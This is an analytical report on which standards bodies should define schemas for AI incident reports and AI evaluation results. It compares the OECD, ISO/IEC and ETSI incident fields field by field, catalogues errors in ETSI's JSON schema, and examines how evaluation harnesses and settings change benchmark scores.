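# Which standards bodies should set the schemas for AI evaluations and AI incident reports

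## What these schemas are and which bodies can write them

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system led to harm. An AI evaluation result records the tasks, settings, software and score for one test of an AI system. Laws and voluntary codes now call for AI developers to provide both, but the people who write and keep these records have not agreed on a format for either.

A schema, or data model, is a fixed list of the fields in a record. It defines each field's meaning and permitted values, and whether the field may stay blank. A field, such as "severity" or "model version", is called a data element. ISO and IEC, two worldwide standards organisations, are drafting a schema for incident reports. The European standards body ETSI and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, have published their own, and a research coalition has published one for evaluation results.

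### One incident and one evaluation

Suppose a logistics firm lets an AI system write its warehouse rota. The system gives one employee three double shifts in a row, and she collapses and spends a night in hospital. The table below shows what a report of the event might look like. It uses a simplified selection of the fields and permitted values from the incident format that ETSI (2026) published in March.

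| Field | Permitted values | May it stay blank? | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | free text | no | Rota system assigns consecutive double shifts |
| Link between system and event | direct cause, contributing factor, human error, others | no | contributing factor |
| Severity | hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, other | no | incident |
| Harm type | physical, psychological, environmental, others | no | physical |
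| Date | year-month-day | yes | 2026-02-12 |
| Product and version | free text | yes | Shiftwright 4.2 |
| Affected parties | workers, consumers, children, others | yes | workers |

A second database might have a free-text field for the harmed person but no field for the affected group, so its entry for the same event might read "night-shift picker". A labour inspector who searches both databases for "workers" would find the event only in the first. If the second database also lacks a version field, she could not tell whether the supplier had already fixed the fault.

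In August 2024, Ledford searched two public trackers for AI harms to workers (*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, 2025). The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to sort news stories into incidents, has a "workers" tag, and a query for the United States since January 2023 returned 600 incidents. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which takes submissions from the public, had no such tag, so Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents, ran keyword searches, read the results and kept 57. The two counts are not directly comparable, because 35% of the OECD incidents were future threats, which Ledford left out of the AIID set. But reaching the 57 took a lot of reading and judgement, and another researcher might well have arrived at a different number.

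The mismatch goes beyond one tag. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared AIID with another public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, and found six fields in common: identifier, title, description, date, deployer and developer. Only AIID recorded the harmed parties, and only AIAAIC recorded the country and the sector. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) adds that neither had a field for severity, cause or software version. The two papers differ on whether AIAAIC has a field for describing the incident, the sort of doubt that arises when a field is named but not defined.

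A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. An evaluation is one test of a system, including the settings, software and scoring that produced the result, so two evaluations on the same benchmark can give different scores. The invented record below describes an evaluation in which a laboratory sends 500 provocative prompts to a chatbot and counts the abusive replies. It follows the five-block format in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026).

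| Block | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | independent laboratory, its own test run |
| Model | Heron-2, through the developer's hosted service |
| Settings | temperature (randomness of the replies) 0.7, one reply per prompt |
| Result | 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower is better |
| Individual answers | separate file with the 500 prompts and replies |

A database that keeps only the model, the benchmark and the score loses the words "lower is better", and a reader who assumes the opposite will rank Heron-2 below a model that scored 0.60 and was about twice as abusive. Missing software details cause trouble in real records too. Batzner and colleagues cite the language model LLaMA 65B, for which different evaluators published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The evaluators had used different software to run the test. If a schema has a field for the software,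 readers can see that they shouldn't compare the two scores as if they came from the same test, though they still can't tell which score better measures the model.

### Five layers of a reporting system

People who call for "a standard for incident reporting" may mean any of five things, and no single organisation can settle all five.

| Layer | What it fixes | In the warehouse case | Who can settle it |
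|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | what the words mean | whether the collapse is an "AI incident" | a standards body for its own records, a legislator for the law |
| Data elements | which facts a record holds | severity, harm type, version | a standards body, though a regulator may ask for more |
| File format | how a computer stores the facts | a text file in JSON, a common notation for data | a standards body or an open coalition |
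| Duty to report | who reports, when and to whom | whether the firm must notify an authority, and by what date | a legislator or regulator |
| Exchange | how records travel between databases | whether a labour inspector abroad can find and read the report | a standards body for the technique, the law for the permission |

The definition of an incident determines which events are counted. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four harms: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An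 AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such a harm. The ISO/IEC draft, which its editor presents in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* (Garris), defines an incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", including near misses. If a manager had spotted the rota before the employee collapsed, the event would be a hazard under the OECD definition but an incident under the ISO/IEC one, so two accurate databases using different definitions would publish different totals for the same year.

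Small changes in wording can also affect whether borderline cases count as incidents. Agarwal and Nene doubt that AIAAIC's entry on Adobe, which trained an image model on competitors' pictures, describes an AI incident. The OECD wording they quote covers harm and infringements of human rights. The wording above also names intellectual property, which makes the case for counting the entry as an incident stronger.

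A standards body can choose its own definition, but a legislator can write a different one into law. The EU's AI Act, which ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) quotes at length, requires reports of "serious incidents", which for injuries means death or serious harm to a person's health. A regulator or a court decides whether a night in hospital is serious enough. The OECD expected such differences. According to its *Name it to tame it*, the definitions leave each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

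The most damaging confusion is about the duty to report, because "mandatory" means different things in a schema and in a law. A law can require someone to file a report, whereas a mandatory field in a schema only means that a record is incomplete without it. Garris lists what the ISO/IEC draft leaves out: who is responsible for reporting, to whom, what criteria make an event reportable, and who should run the reporting system. Perset and colleagues likewise offer their list as a complement to national reporting systems, not a replacement. Two companies can create a reporting duty between themselves by contract, but imposing one on a whole industry requires public authority. Similarly, a coalition can decide how to record an evaluation's score, but only a law or regulator can make a developer run the evaluation and hand over the result.

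Standards bodies can settle only part of how incident records are exchanged. ETSI has specified a directory that lists each incident database's type, name, address, contact and any limits on access, so that one database can find another. The directory works without anyone's permission as long as the records are public. But a regulator needs a legal basis to send a company's confidential report to a colleague abroad, and a file format can't provide that.

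### The candidate bodies

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the joint ISO and IEC committee for artificial intelligence. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, and each participating member has one vote. An archived ISO page lists 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020. Companies take part through national committees. The American committee's page, INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants. SC 42's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

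The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Its full members are governments. Companies and universities can join its technical work, but only governments can vote on texts with regulatory implications. The ITU calls its standards "Recommendations", and they become binding only when a country writes them into its own law.

IEEE is a professional association of engineers based in the United States, and its standards are voluntary. Depending on the project, either individuals or companies join the group that votes on a draft, and countries have no vote.

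CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the joint AI committee that two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. The European Commission explains that experts apply through their national bodies, which do the voting, with more weight for larger countries. The committee's documents can gain a legal effect that most others lack. If the Commission has requested a standard to support a law, reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard with a presumption of conformity. This means authorities presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and they bear the burden of proving otherwise.

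ETSI is the third European organisation that the EU recognises for this purpose. Companies, public authorities and universities join it directly, rather than through a national body, and vote in its technical committees. Its incident format is a Technical Specification, which a committee can approve by itself and which carries no presumption of conformity.

The OECD has 38 member countries, most of them rich. Their governments make its decisions, usually by consensus, and its reports and frameworks are not legally binding. Three OECD staff members wrote the incident framework, and a group of outside experts reviewed it. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works within the OECD, approved it by written procedure in December 2024.

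The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency with no members or votes. It consults the public and then publishes guidance, which companies may ignore unless another rule or a contract requires them to follow it.

Open coalitions publish community specifications, which are formats developed outside the formal standards bodies. EvalEval, a coalition of AI evaluation researchers hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, publishes the Every Eval Ever schema. About 150 researchers gave feedback on the schema, and the project's core maintainers make the final decision in disputes, according to Batzner and colleagues. MLCommons is a more formal consortium of companies and universities, best known for its MLPerf benchmarks, which measure the speed of AI hardware and software. Neither group's documents have legal force of their own.

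### Why "regional" and "global" are loose labels

Whether a body is global, regional or informal is a roughly accurate guide to who votes in it, but a much weaker guide to who writes its schemas or who will use them.

ETSI is based in France and recognized by the EU, yet it subtitled the first part of its incident specification "Global Framework", and it took the structure of the incident report from the OECD. The OECD offers its list as a benchmark for the whole world, although most countries are not members. Countries around the world vote on the ISO/IEC standard, but the project began when the OECD asked SC 42 to turn that same list into an international standard. Garris, the project's editor, gives a NIST email address, and ISO names the American National Standards Institute as the committee's secretariat. The standard is not an American one, since the national bodies decide on it, but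 a NIST employee who drafts the text can shape it more than most of the countries that vote on it.

The same people also contribute to the work of several bodies. The four co-chairs of the OECD's expert group on incidents included an official of the European Commission and one from NIST, and Perset and colleagues thank contributors from CEN-CENELEC, IEEE and the organisation behind AIID. The bodies also share texts. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft on how AI systems should log events, is both an ISO/IEC draft and a European one linked to the AI Act. The choice between a regional and a global body hardly arises for such a text, because both vote on the same document.

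### Four tests

Since the labels settle so little, the comparison has to rest on what each body can deliver.

Speed is the time from the decision to write a schema to a version people can use in their software, plus the time needed to revise it when AI systems change. A published draft gets some credit for speed if its fields are stable enough to build on.

Interoperability is the degree to which a person or program can correctly read a record made under one schema using another. Two schemas with identical field names are not interoperable if "incident" includes near misses in only one of them.

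A schema counts as in use when companies fill it in, regulators accept the resulting records, and software produces records in that format. Publication and a formal vote are not evidence of use.

Legitimacy is a body's standing to decide for others. It depends on whether the people who must file the reports and the people whom AI systems may harm could really take part, whether the body followed known rules, and whether any public authority has recognised the result. Legitimacy matters more for a list of fields that a regulator will enforce than for a file format that anyone may ignore.

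## Writing the incident schema: the OECD list and its ISO and ETSI versions

ISO/IEC and ETSI both built their incident schemas on a list that the OECD published in February 2025. The list has 29 fields, which the OECD calls criteria, and seven of them are mandatory. ISO/IEC is expanding the list into an international standard, and ETSI has copied it into a machine-readable format. ETSI's version keeps some of the original's gaps and adds new errors.

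### How the OECD chose its 29 fields

Perset and colleagues began with four sources: AIID and the OECD's AI classification scheme, product recalls portal and AI Incidents Monitor (AIM). From these they drew up 88 candidate fields in eight groups. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources, then added 19 that they considered essential and that the ten didn't cover.

| Group | Candidates | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
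|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | title; description; link between system and event; submitter; supporting material | date; country; system name and version; developer or deployer |
| Harm details | 17 | severity; harm type | quantity of harm; unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | 10 | none | affected parties; effect on rights; AI principles concerned |
| Economic context | 11 | none | industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
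| Data and input | 10 | none | link to training data |
| AI model | 15 | none | link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several systems |
| Task and output | 5 | none | task; level of autonomy |
| Other | 6 | none | actions taken; steps to reproduce; additional information |

Candidate fields on harm and technical detail were cut the most. Only four of 17 on harm were kept, along with three of 15 on the model and one of ten on training data. The three-of-four rule may explain part of this, since only two of the sources record AI incidents, and a recall notice for a pushchair doesn't need a field on training data. Passing the rule is also weaker evidence of common practice than it seems, because a field could pass by appearing only in the OECD's own products.

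Being common didn't make a field mandatory, either. Country, industry and affected parties passed the three-of-four test but are optional, while the submitter's details, one of the 19 additions, are mandatory. Perset and colleagues describe the seven mandatory fields as the information needed to understand the incident, its impacts and its link to the AI system. Yet a report can contain all seven without identifying the system. In the warehouse case, the employee who collapsed could complete these fields without naming the software, her employer, the country or the date, though she might mention them in the description.

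This leniency is reasonable because the OECD wants anyone to be able to report an incident, and the employee may not know who supplied the software. But it makes it harder to work out later whether two reports describe the same event. The list has no field for an incident number, though AIM assigns its own numbers and any other database could do the same. Suppose the employee reports the collapse to a labour inspector and her doctor reports it to a health regulator. The two databases will assign different numbers, no field will connect the records, and an analyst who merges the databases may count one collapse twice.

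Most fields offer a list of options, which makes reports easier to compare. Ten fields let the reporter tick several options, three combine options with free text, six are checkboxes with space for a short explanation, and two allow a single choice. Seven take only free text, links or files, and the last takes a date.

Severity is one of the fields that allow several ticks, which is odd for a scale. Its values are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other", so it combines whether harm occurred with how bad it was or could have been. A careful reporter might tick "incident" for the night in hospital and "serious hazard" because the same rota could have put an exhausted driver on the road. Both answers are defensible, but anyone who counts incidents by severity then needs a rule for records with two severity values. In the field for the quantity of harm, reporters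 can tick options such as "injury" and "economic losses" but have no obvious place to enter the number of injuries or the amount of money lost.

### Seven more fields in the ISO/IEC draft

BSI, the British national standards body, invited comments on a proposed ISO/IEC standard titled *Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*. According to the proposal, countries would otherwise develop their own formats, and aligning them later would take more time and effort. The framework is not meant for monitoring products after sale or for proving that an AI system caused an incident, which is for the appropriate authority to investigate. If a submitter enters "direct cause" in the field for the link between system and event, the entry therefore records what the submitter believes, and a database that published it as a finding would mislead its readers.

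Garris gives the working draft 36 fields in five categories: administrative information, incident information, AI system information, incident analysis and "other". Incident information, which covers the harm, is the largest. His slides don't list the fields, so it is hard to tell what the committee has added. Some clues come from the frameworks he compared with the draft, which include two security catalogues (CVE for software vulnerabilities, MITRE ATLAS for attacks on AI systems), American and European reporting rules for medical devices, the US consumer safety regulator's form for unsafe products, the EU AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI. Garris intends the standard to complement these. For example, a hospital that already reports faulty scanners to a device regulator could use the ISO/IEC fields to describe the AI system inside the scanner and the harm it did.

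His guiding principle is backward compatibility with the OECD framework, meaning that an OECD report should still work under the new standard. If the committee makes a new field mandatory, every existing OECD report becomes incomplete. It can add permitted values to a field but can't safely remove any, because old records may contain them. It also has to keep the meanings stable, which its own definition of an incident makes harder.

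That definition includes near misses, which OECD reports list under severity as "hazard". If the committee keeps the OECD's severity values, the rota that a manager caught in time will be an incident with the severity "hazard". One program might count it because it is an incident record, and another might skip it because the severity field doesn't contain the word "incident". Matching field names alone won't prevent this, but the committee could rename the severity levels or add a note on counting.

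All of this may change. In June 2026 ISO's catalogue page for the project, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, still showed it at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, with a draft prepared by a working group. (The label "Draft International Standard", a later stage, appears in one line of Garris's slides, but the next few lines match the catalogue.) Garris's target date for publication is October 2027. A company that builds the 36 fields into its software now should expect to revise them.

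### ETSI's directory and its plans for security

According to Part 1, ETSI split its specification into parts because people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI security need different information. ETSI also identified three groups of users: independent collectors of incidents, governments with their own repositories, and companies that handle vulnerabilities in their own products. Part 1 specifies the directory rather than a single database for all three groups. Each directory entry describes one resource in seven fields, five of which are mandatory.

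The resource can be an incident database, a technical specification, background information such as a list of an AI system's components, or another directory. Because directories can point to one another, nobody has to run a central register. ETSI borrowed the design from GCVE, a decentralised system for identifying software vulnerabilities. The directory is probably the most durable part of the specification, since it works whatever schema each database uses. It also looks unfinished, because the web address in ETSI's sample entry for its own list of resources ends in "[TBD]".

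Part 2 specifies a general incident report, which ETSI calls the common container. Part 3 is to be a security container. In June 2026 the responsible committee's web page, *TC SAI*, included the first two parts in its short selection of documents but not the third, which weakly suggests that Part 3 hasn't come out. A security container is plausibly needed. *Position* (2024), a proposed taxonomy for AI security incidents, observes that an incident with an attacker calls for different information from other incidents. Nobody needs to know how an intruder got in for the warehouse case, but that would be among the first things to record if someone had tampered with the rota system to shut the warehouse down.

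Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* describes an earlier plan for a common incident format together with a "Common Incident Scoring System", which Part 2 lacks. A scoring system could have given reporters a method for choosing a severity level. Reporters using Part 2 have only the names of the levels and the definitions in Part 1.

Those definitions don't fit together well. ETSI took most of them from the OECD but took "serious incident" from the EU AI Act, including the clause on infringing "obligations under Union law" that protect fundamental rights. On a literal reading, an AI system in Kenya that could plausibly cause a serious human rights violation is a serious hazard, but the violation itself isn't a serious incident under that clause, because no Union law applied. This is awkward for a specification subtitled "Global Framework", and replacing the EU wording with the OECD's would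 fix it.

### ETSI's copy of the OECD list, field by field

The container in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) has 30 fields, made up of the OECD's 29 and a version number for the format. Eight are mandatory: the seven that the OECD requires and the version number. Sixteen of the OECD's 29 fields have the same content in ETSI's version, apart from small differences in punctuation and notation: title, description, date, country, system name and version, developer, affected parties, industry, business function, breadth of deployment, training data, model, usage rights, autonomy, actions taken and additional information. The other 13 differ as follows.

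| Field | OECD list | ETSI text | Effect on a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between system and event | "failure to comply with legal frameworks" | "legal obligation omission" | probably the same meaning, but a program won't match the two phrases |
| Submitter | email, role, affiliation | also a physical address | a nervous witness has more to disclose |
| Supporting material | text, links or uploaded files | a location, preferably a link | the reporter has to put a photograph online first |
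| Severity | five levels, up to "disaster" | four levels, with "incident" twice | a disaster goes into free text or under a lower level |
| Harm type | "public interest/critical infrastructure" is one value | two separate values | an OECD record doesn't show which of the two to choose |
| Quantity of harm | "number of affected stakeholders" | "quantification" | readers can't tell what the reporter counted |
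| Unintended or wrongful use | someone used the system in that way | the incident was linked to the system in that way | misuse and malfunction become hard to tell apart |
| Effect on rights | human or fundamental rights | human rights or "fundamental values" | wider and vaguer |
| AI principles | "inclusive growth" | "inclusivity" | the economic element disappears |
| Critical infrastructure | a link to its functioning | a significant effect on it | small disruptions drop out |
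| Several AI systems | the systems interacted | the incident involved several systems | two systems that failed separately now qualify |
| Task | eight tasks, including "content generation" | seven tasks, without it | generated text and images go into free text |
| Reproducing the incident | steps to reproduce it | steps already taken to reproduce it | instructions turn into a history |

Some of these are small, but others look like mistakes, especially the missing "disaster", because ETSI defines an AI disaster in Part 1 as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A database that used ETSI's list would have no standard entry for the events its users would most want to find.

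The absence of "content generation" from the list would affect more records. Agarwal and Nene examined six incidents that the AIAAIC Repository dated to 2024 and classed as global. Judging by their headlines, four involved generated text or images, including fake celebrity pornography and invented comments by Vladimir Putin. Six incidents are far too few to estimate how common such cases are. ETSI lets reporters describe the task in free text, so one might write "image generation", another might write "deepfake", and a third might choose "interaction support/chatbots", which is on the list. Anyone counting incidents with generated content would then have to search by keyword, as Ledford did for harms to workers.

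### Errors in the computer-readable version

Part 2 also contains the schema as code, in an annex that ETSI marks as normative, which means that it forms part of the specification's requirements. The code follows JSON Schema, a notation for writing rules about JSON records. A program called a validator reads the rules, checks each incoming record against them and rejects the records that break one. As printed, the code doesn't get that far, because it isn't valid JSON. The list of permitted values for the link between system and event begins like this:

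```
"enum": [
  "direct cause"
  "contributing factor",
```

Five commas are missing from the lists of values, including one after "direct cause", and two values lack a closing quotation mark. The date field has the labels "day", "month" and "year" with nothing after them, and the five fields that combine a yes/no answer with an explanation don't follow the notation at all. A program that tried to load the file would stop at the first error and load none of the 30 fields. The schema for the directory in Part 1 has similar errors.

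Two "tbd" placeholders are less serious because they are inside quotation marks, so a program can still read the file. One is in place of the edition of JSON Schema the file follows, so a validator would have to assume one. The other is in place of the file's permanent address, so a record can't point to an official copy of the rules.

A programmer could repair most of the punctuation in a few minutes. The repaired file would still be unofficial, because ETSI states that its published PDF prevails over any other version. Two programmers might also complete the date field differently. No corrected version seems to have appeared since March 2026. The punctuation may have been correct in ETSI's working files and corrupted in the conversion to PDF. Other faults are in the content, so repairing the punctuation would not fix them.

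The most damaging mismatch is that ETSI's text allows several values and free text in most of its option lists, whereas the code allows exactly one value from the fixed list. Suppose the warehouse employee has a head injury and then panic attacks. Under the text, she can enter both "physical" and "psychological" harm. A validator that followed the code would reject her report until she deleted one, and a later search for psychological harm might miss the case. The code also prevents reporters from using free text for values missing from the lists. The text lets them enter "disaster" or "content generation", but the validator would reject both. It would also reject old OECD records that contain either value, so a database couldn't import them unchanged.

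This rule affects the submitter field most. In the text, the field holds a name, affiliation, physical address and email address, along with a category such as "AI system user", but the code permits only the category. A regulator would know that a user had filed the report but not which user, and couldn't contact them with questions.

Three fields in the code have the wrong description, apparently copied from elsewhere in the file. The most serious error is in the mandatory field for supporting material, which is labelled as the organisation that developed or deployed the system. Software often generates an online form from these descriptions. Anyone filling in such a form would see two fields for the developer's name and none for the evidence, and the database would fill up with company names where there should be links. In the other two fields, the quantity of harm is labelled "affected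 parties", and the steps to reproduce an incident are labelled as the actions taken in response to it.

Smaller mismatches would cause failures that are hard to trace. According to the text, capital letters don't matter, but a validator compares values exactly, so "Physical" fails where "physical" passes. "National defence" in the text is "national defense" in the code. One deployment value lacks its closing bracket, and a record passes only if it repeats the mistake. The field for several AI systems starts with one A in the text and two in the code, so a program looking for one name won't find data stored under the other. The version number is also unclear, because the instructions call for commas between the numbers but the example has full stops, and the text starts at 1.0.0 while the code starts at 1.0.1.

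A new edition could correct all of these problems, and none of them counts against the design. But they show that the work doesn't end with publication. A supplier that wants to use the container today has to write its own corrected schema, so one supplier's records may fail another's checks even though both followed ETSI.

### Formats that didn't start from the OECD list

Agarwal and Nene also proposed a schema of 30 fields, which they built from AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and other collections. Agarwal works at the technical centre of India's communications ministry. Four of the fields hold the submitter's details and stay hidden from the public. Unlike the OECD list, the schema has fields for an incident number and the cause of the incident. It also has eight fields for types of harm, from physical to legal, so a reporter can describe each one instead of ticking a box. But it has no field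 for the system's autonomy, actions taken afterwards or steps to reproduce the incident.

They extended this with categories for telecoms, energy and other critical digital infrastructure. A reporter can state which part of a network failed (core network, base stations, cloud services and so on) and whether the cause was a wrong setting, a missed maintenance alert, a security weakness or a human error. An engineer at another operator needs this sort of detail to prevent a repeat. In the OECD list, it would go in the free-text description, if the reporter included it at all.

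The Indian severity scale shows why nobody can match two schemas by field name alone. Suppose an AI system that manages network capacity cuts off mobile service across a country, and engineers restore it six hours later. Agarwal and Nene classify a major nationwide outage as "critical", the highest of four levels. ETSI's definition of a serious incident covers a disruption of infrastructure only if it is both serious and irreversible. ETSI's users would therefore record this outage as a plain "incident", unless it also led to a death or to serious harm of another kind. A conversion program that matched the top levels of the two scales would misclassify it.

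Perset and colleagues describe a different approach at AIID, which collects incident data in two steps. Members of the public submit a short form, which editors review and publish. Trained annotators then add detail under separate taxonomies, one with 70 criteria and another with 18. The larger one covers the sector, the location, the type of harm and the AI system. Agarwal and Nene criticise AIID for having no fields for sector or location, but this is true only of its seven basic fields.

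A flaw report has a different purpose from all of these. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which Sean McGregor of AIID co-wrote, is about outsiders who find flaws in general-purpose AI systems and want to disclose them. ETSI reprints the paper's "flaw report card" next to the OECD table, but modelled its own container on the OECD list. Suppose a researcher discovers an instruction that makes the rota software ignore legal rest periods, but no employee has been injured yet. The supplier needs the software version and a way to repeat the fault. ETSI's container has fields for both, but they are optional, while severity and harm type are mandatory. The researcher could enter "hazard" and guess at the harm. A separate flaw format would suit her better, and if it shared the incident schema's fields for the system and its version, investigators could connect any later injury to her warning.

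### A short list or a long one

The first argument for a short list is that the volunteers who file reports have little time. AIID, which has seven basic fields, had collected 759 incidents by September 2024 from people who were neither required to contribute nor rewarded for it. Agarwal and Nene found that four named individuals had submitted about half of its incidents by May 2024. If each report had taken them an hour instead of ten minutes, they would presumably have submitted fewer. This isn't proven, because no one has run the same database with both a long form and a short one.

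Many reporters also can't know the answers. A warehouse employee has no idea whether the fault lay in the training data. If that field is mandatory, she will guess or abandon the report, and a guess is worse than a blank because it looks like a real answer.

ETSI's experience adds a technical argument. ETSI set out to copy the OECD's list but changed the content of 13 of the 29 fields, mostly with no visible reason. Each additional field with a list of values gives every body that adopts the OECD's list another chance to make such changes.

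The argument for a long list is that some facts are lost if nobody writes them down at the time. The supplier of the rota software may replace version 4.2 within a month, and afterwards nobody may be able to say which version assigned the shifts. Missing facts already limit the existing databases. Agarwal and Nene found it hard to judge the severity of incidents from either AIID or AIAAIC, which hold well over a thousand records between them. Garris calls his 36 fields "minimally sufficient", so at least one group of specialists thinks 29 is too few. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a standard set of components for mandatory reports, as part of a system that would also take voluntary and citizen reports.

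CSET's combination suggests a way to reconcile the two arguments, because they are largely about different people. The reasons for brevity apply to volunteers and victims, but hardly to a developer that has the logs, knows the version and has staff to fill in a form. A schema can make a field optional for the public and mandatory for developers. Perset and colleagues expect something similar, suggesting that other reporting systems may make more of the 29 fields mandatory. Annotators can fill some of the remaining gaps, as they do at AIID, if someone pays them.

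The OECD's seven mandatory fields are not quite the right set for everyone to share. They cover what happened and how bad it was, but they don't let a database recognise two reports of one event or group the reports about one product. Four more fields would largely fix this: a shared incident number, the date, the country, and the system's name and version. The last three could accept "unknown", so that an employee who doesn't know the product could still complete the report. An analyst would also learn more from "unknown" than from a blank, which may only mean that the reporter skipped the question. The change needn't break compatibility with the OECD list, because a program could convert old reports by entering "unknown" wherever an optional field was empty and assigning each report a number. Telecoms outages, attacks and flaws could then each have an extension with its own fields.

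The OECD could provide evidence on the exact fields. It planned to open AIM to public submissions and test the 29 fields on them. If it published how often reporters leave each optional field blank and how often they choose "other", the ISO/IEC committee could rely on data rather than opinion while its draft can still change.

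## Writing the evaluation schema: research formats and formal standards

ISO/IEC and ETSI could both base their incident schemas on the OECD's list. Evaluation results have no similar official list. The most developed schema for them is Every Eval Ever, which the EvalEval coalition launched in February 2026 and described in a paper in June. Formal standards on AI testing mostly cover test procedures and terminology, and let testers choose the format of the results.

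### One model, two scores

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules a system has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that runs a model on a benchmark and scores the outcome. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, so Astra could reuse earlier work.

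The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. After the launch, a comparison spread between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Both scores are accurate, but only Sol's came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Astra is also far ahead on the Standard harness, so the mistake only exaggerated its lead, but it could have reversed the order of two closely matched models.

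The higher of the two LLaMA 65B scores in the first section came from HELM, Stanford's harness, and the lower came from lm-eval-harness, which the research group EleutherAI maintains. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the LLaMA team had used a third program, adapted from the code of the benchmark's creators. A program can mark a multiple-choice question by reading the letter the model writes, comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters, or comparing the probabilities of the four complete answers. The same model can get a question right under one of these rules and wrong under another.

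Different setups don't always change the scores, though. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* found that nearly every tester sets up GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 hard science questions, differently, yet the developers' scores matched those of independent testers. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but it didn't consider the differences significant because the benchmark is so small. The standard error of a 77% score on 198 questions is √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 198), or about three percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about six points either way. Epoch saw variation in the same range without changing the setup.

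A useful schema needs fields for uncertainty as well as setup, so that readers can tell whether a gap between two scores is meaningful.

### Every Eval Ever, field by field

A record describes one run of an evaluation on one model. Version 0.2.2 of the schema, which Batzner and colleagues document, has nine top-level fields, seven of them mandatory. The table groups these fields with their most important subfields.

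| Part of the record | What it holds | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | schema version, identifier, time someone created the record, time of the evaluation | all except the last |
| Source | whether the result came from a document or a test run, and the evaluator's relationship to the developer | yes |
| Evaluation software | name and version | yes, but "unknown" is a valid entry |
| Model | developer and name, plus the hosted service or local software that ran it | only the first two |
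| Metric and score | what the score measures, its type, and whether lower is better | yes |
| Settings | temperature, maximum length of reply, prompt template and others | no |
| Uncertainty | standard error, confidence interval, number of questions | no |
| Individual answers | link to a companion file with one line per question | no |

Settings are optional despite the ARC-AGI-3 case because most published results come without them, and the coalition preferred an incomplete record to none. The OECD made a similar choice for incident reports.

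Batzner and colleagues tested what these fields can reveal by re-running 14 HELM benchmarks on three older models and comparing their scores with the official ones, question by question. On a reasoning benchmark, Pythia-6.9B scored zero in the official run but low, non-zero scores in the new one. The official run had apparently gone through a hosting company, Together.ai. Each reply began with a line break, which the settings treated as the end of the reply, so the software deleted the text before scoring it. Someone who saw only the official score would have concluded that the model failed every question. A reader can start looking for the cause in the schema's field for the hosted service, but the official records didn't contain enough detail, so the team had to find the cause in HELM's own files.

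Even the name and version of the harness may not be enough to identify a test. HELM's Entity-Matching benchmark asks whether two product listings describe the same item. Batzner and colleagues followed the official recipe and obtained 1,000 questions numbered the same way as the official 1,000, but none of the questions were the same. A different version of pandas, a data-handling library HELM relies on, had put the products in a different order before HELM drew its sample. The researchers caught this because the companion file has a hash, or fingerprint, of each question's text and correct answer. If they had matched the questions by number, they would have compared answers to different questions. Of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, 39 matched, and the other three were all Entity-Matching.

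Settings such as temperature help readers distinguish faults from ordinary randomness. If a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly, two independent runs will both be right or both be wrong with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.82 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.5 when *p* is 0.5. The researchers found about 92% agreement on WikiFact, a factual benchmark, at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the replies vary. The 8% disagreement is consistent with chance at that setting, but it would need an explanation at a temperature of zero.

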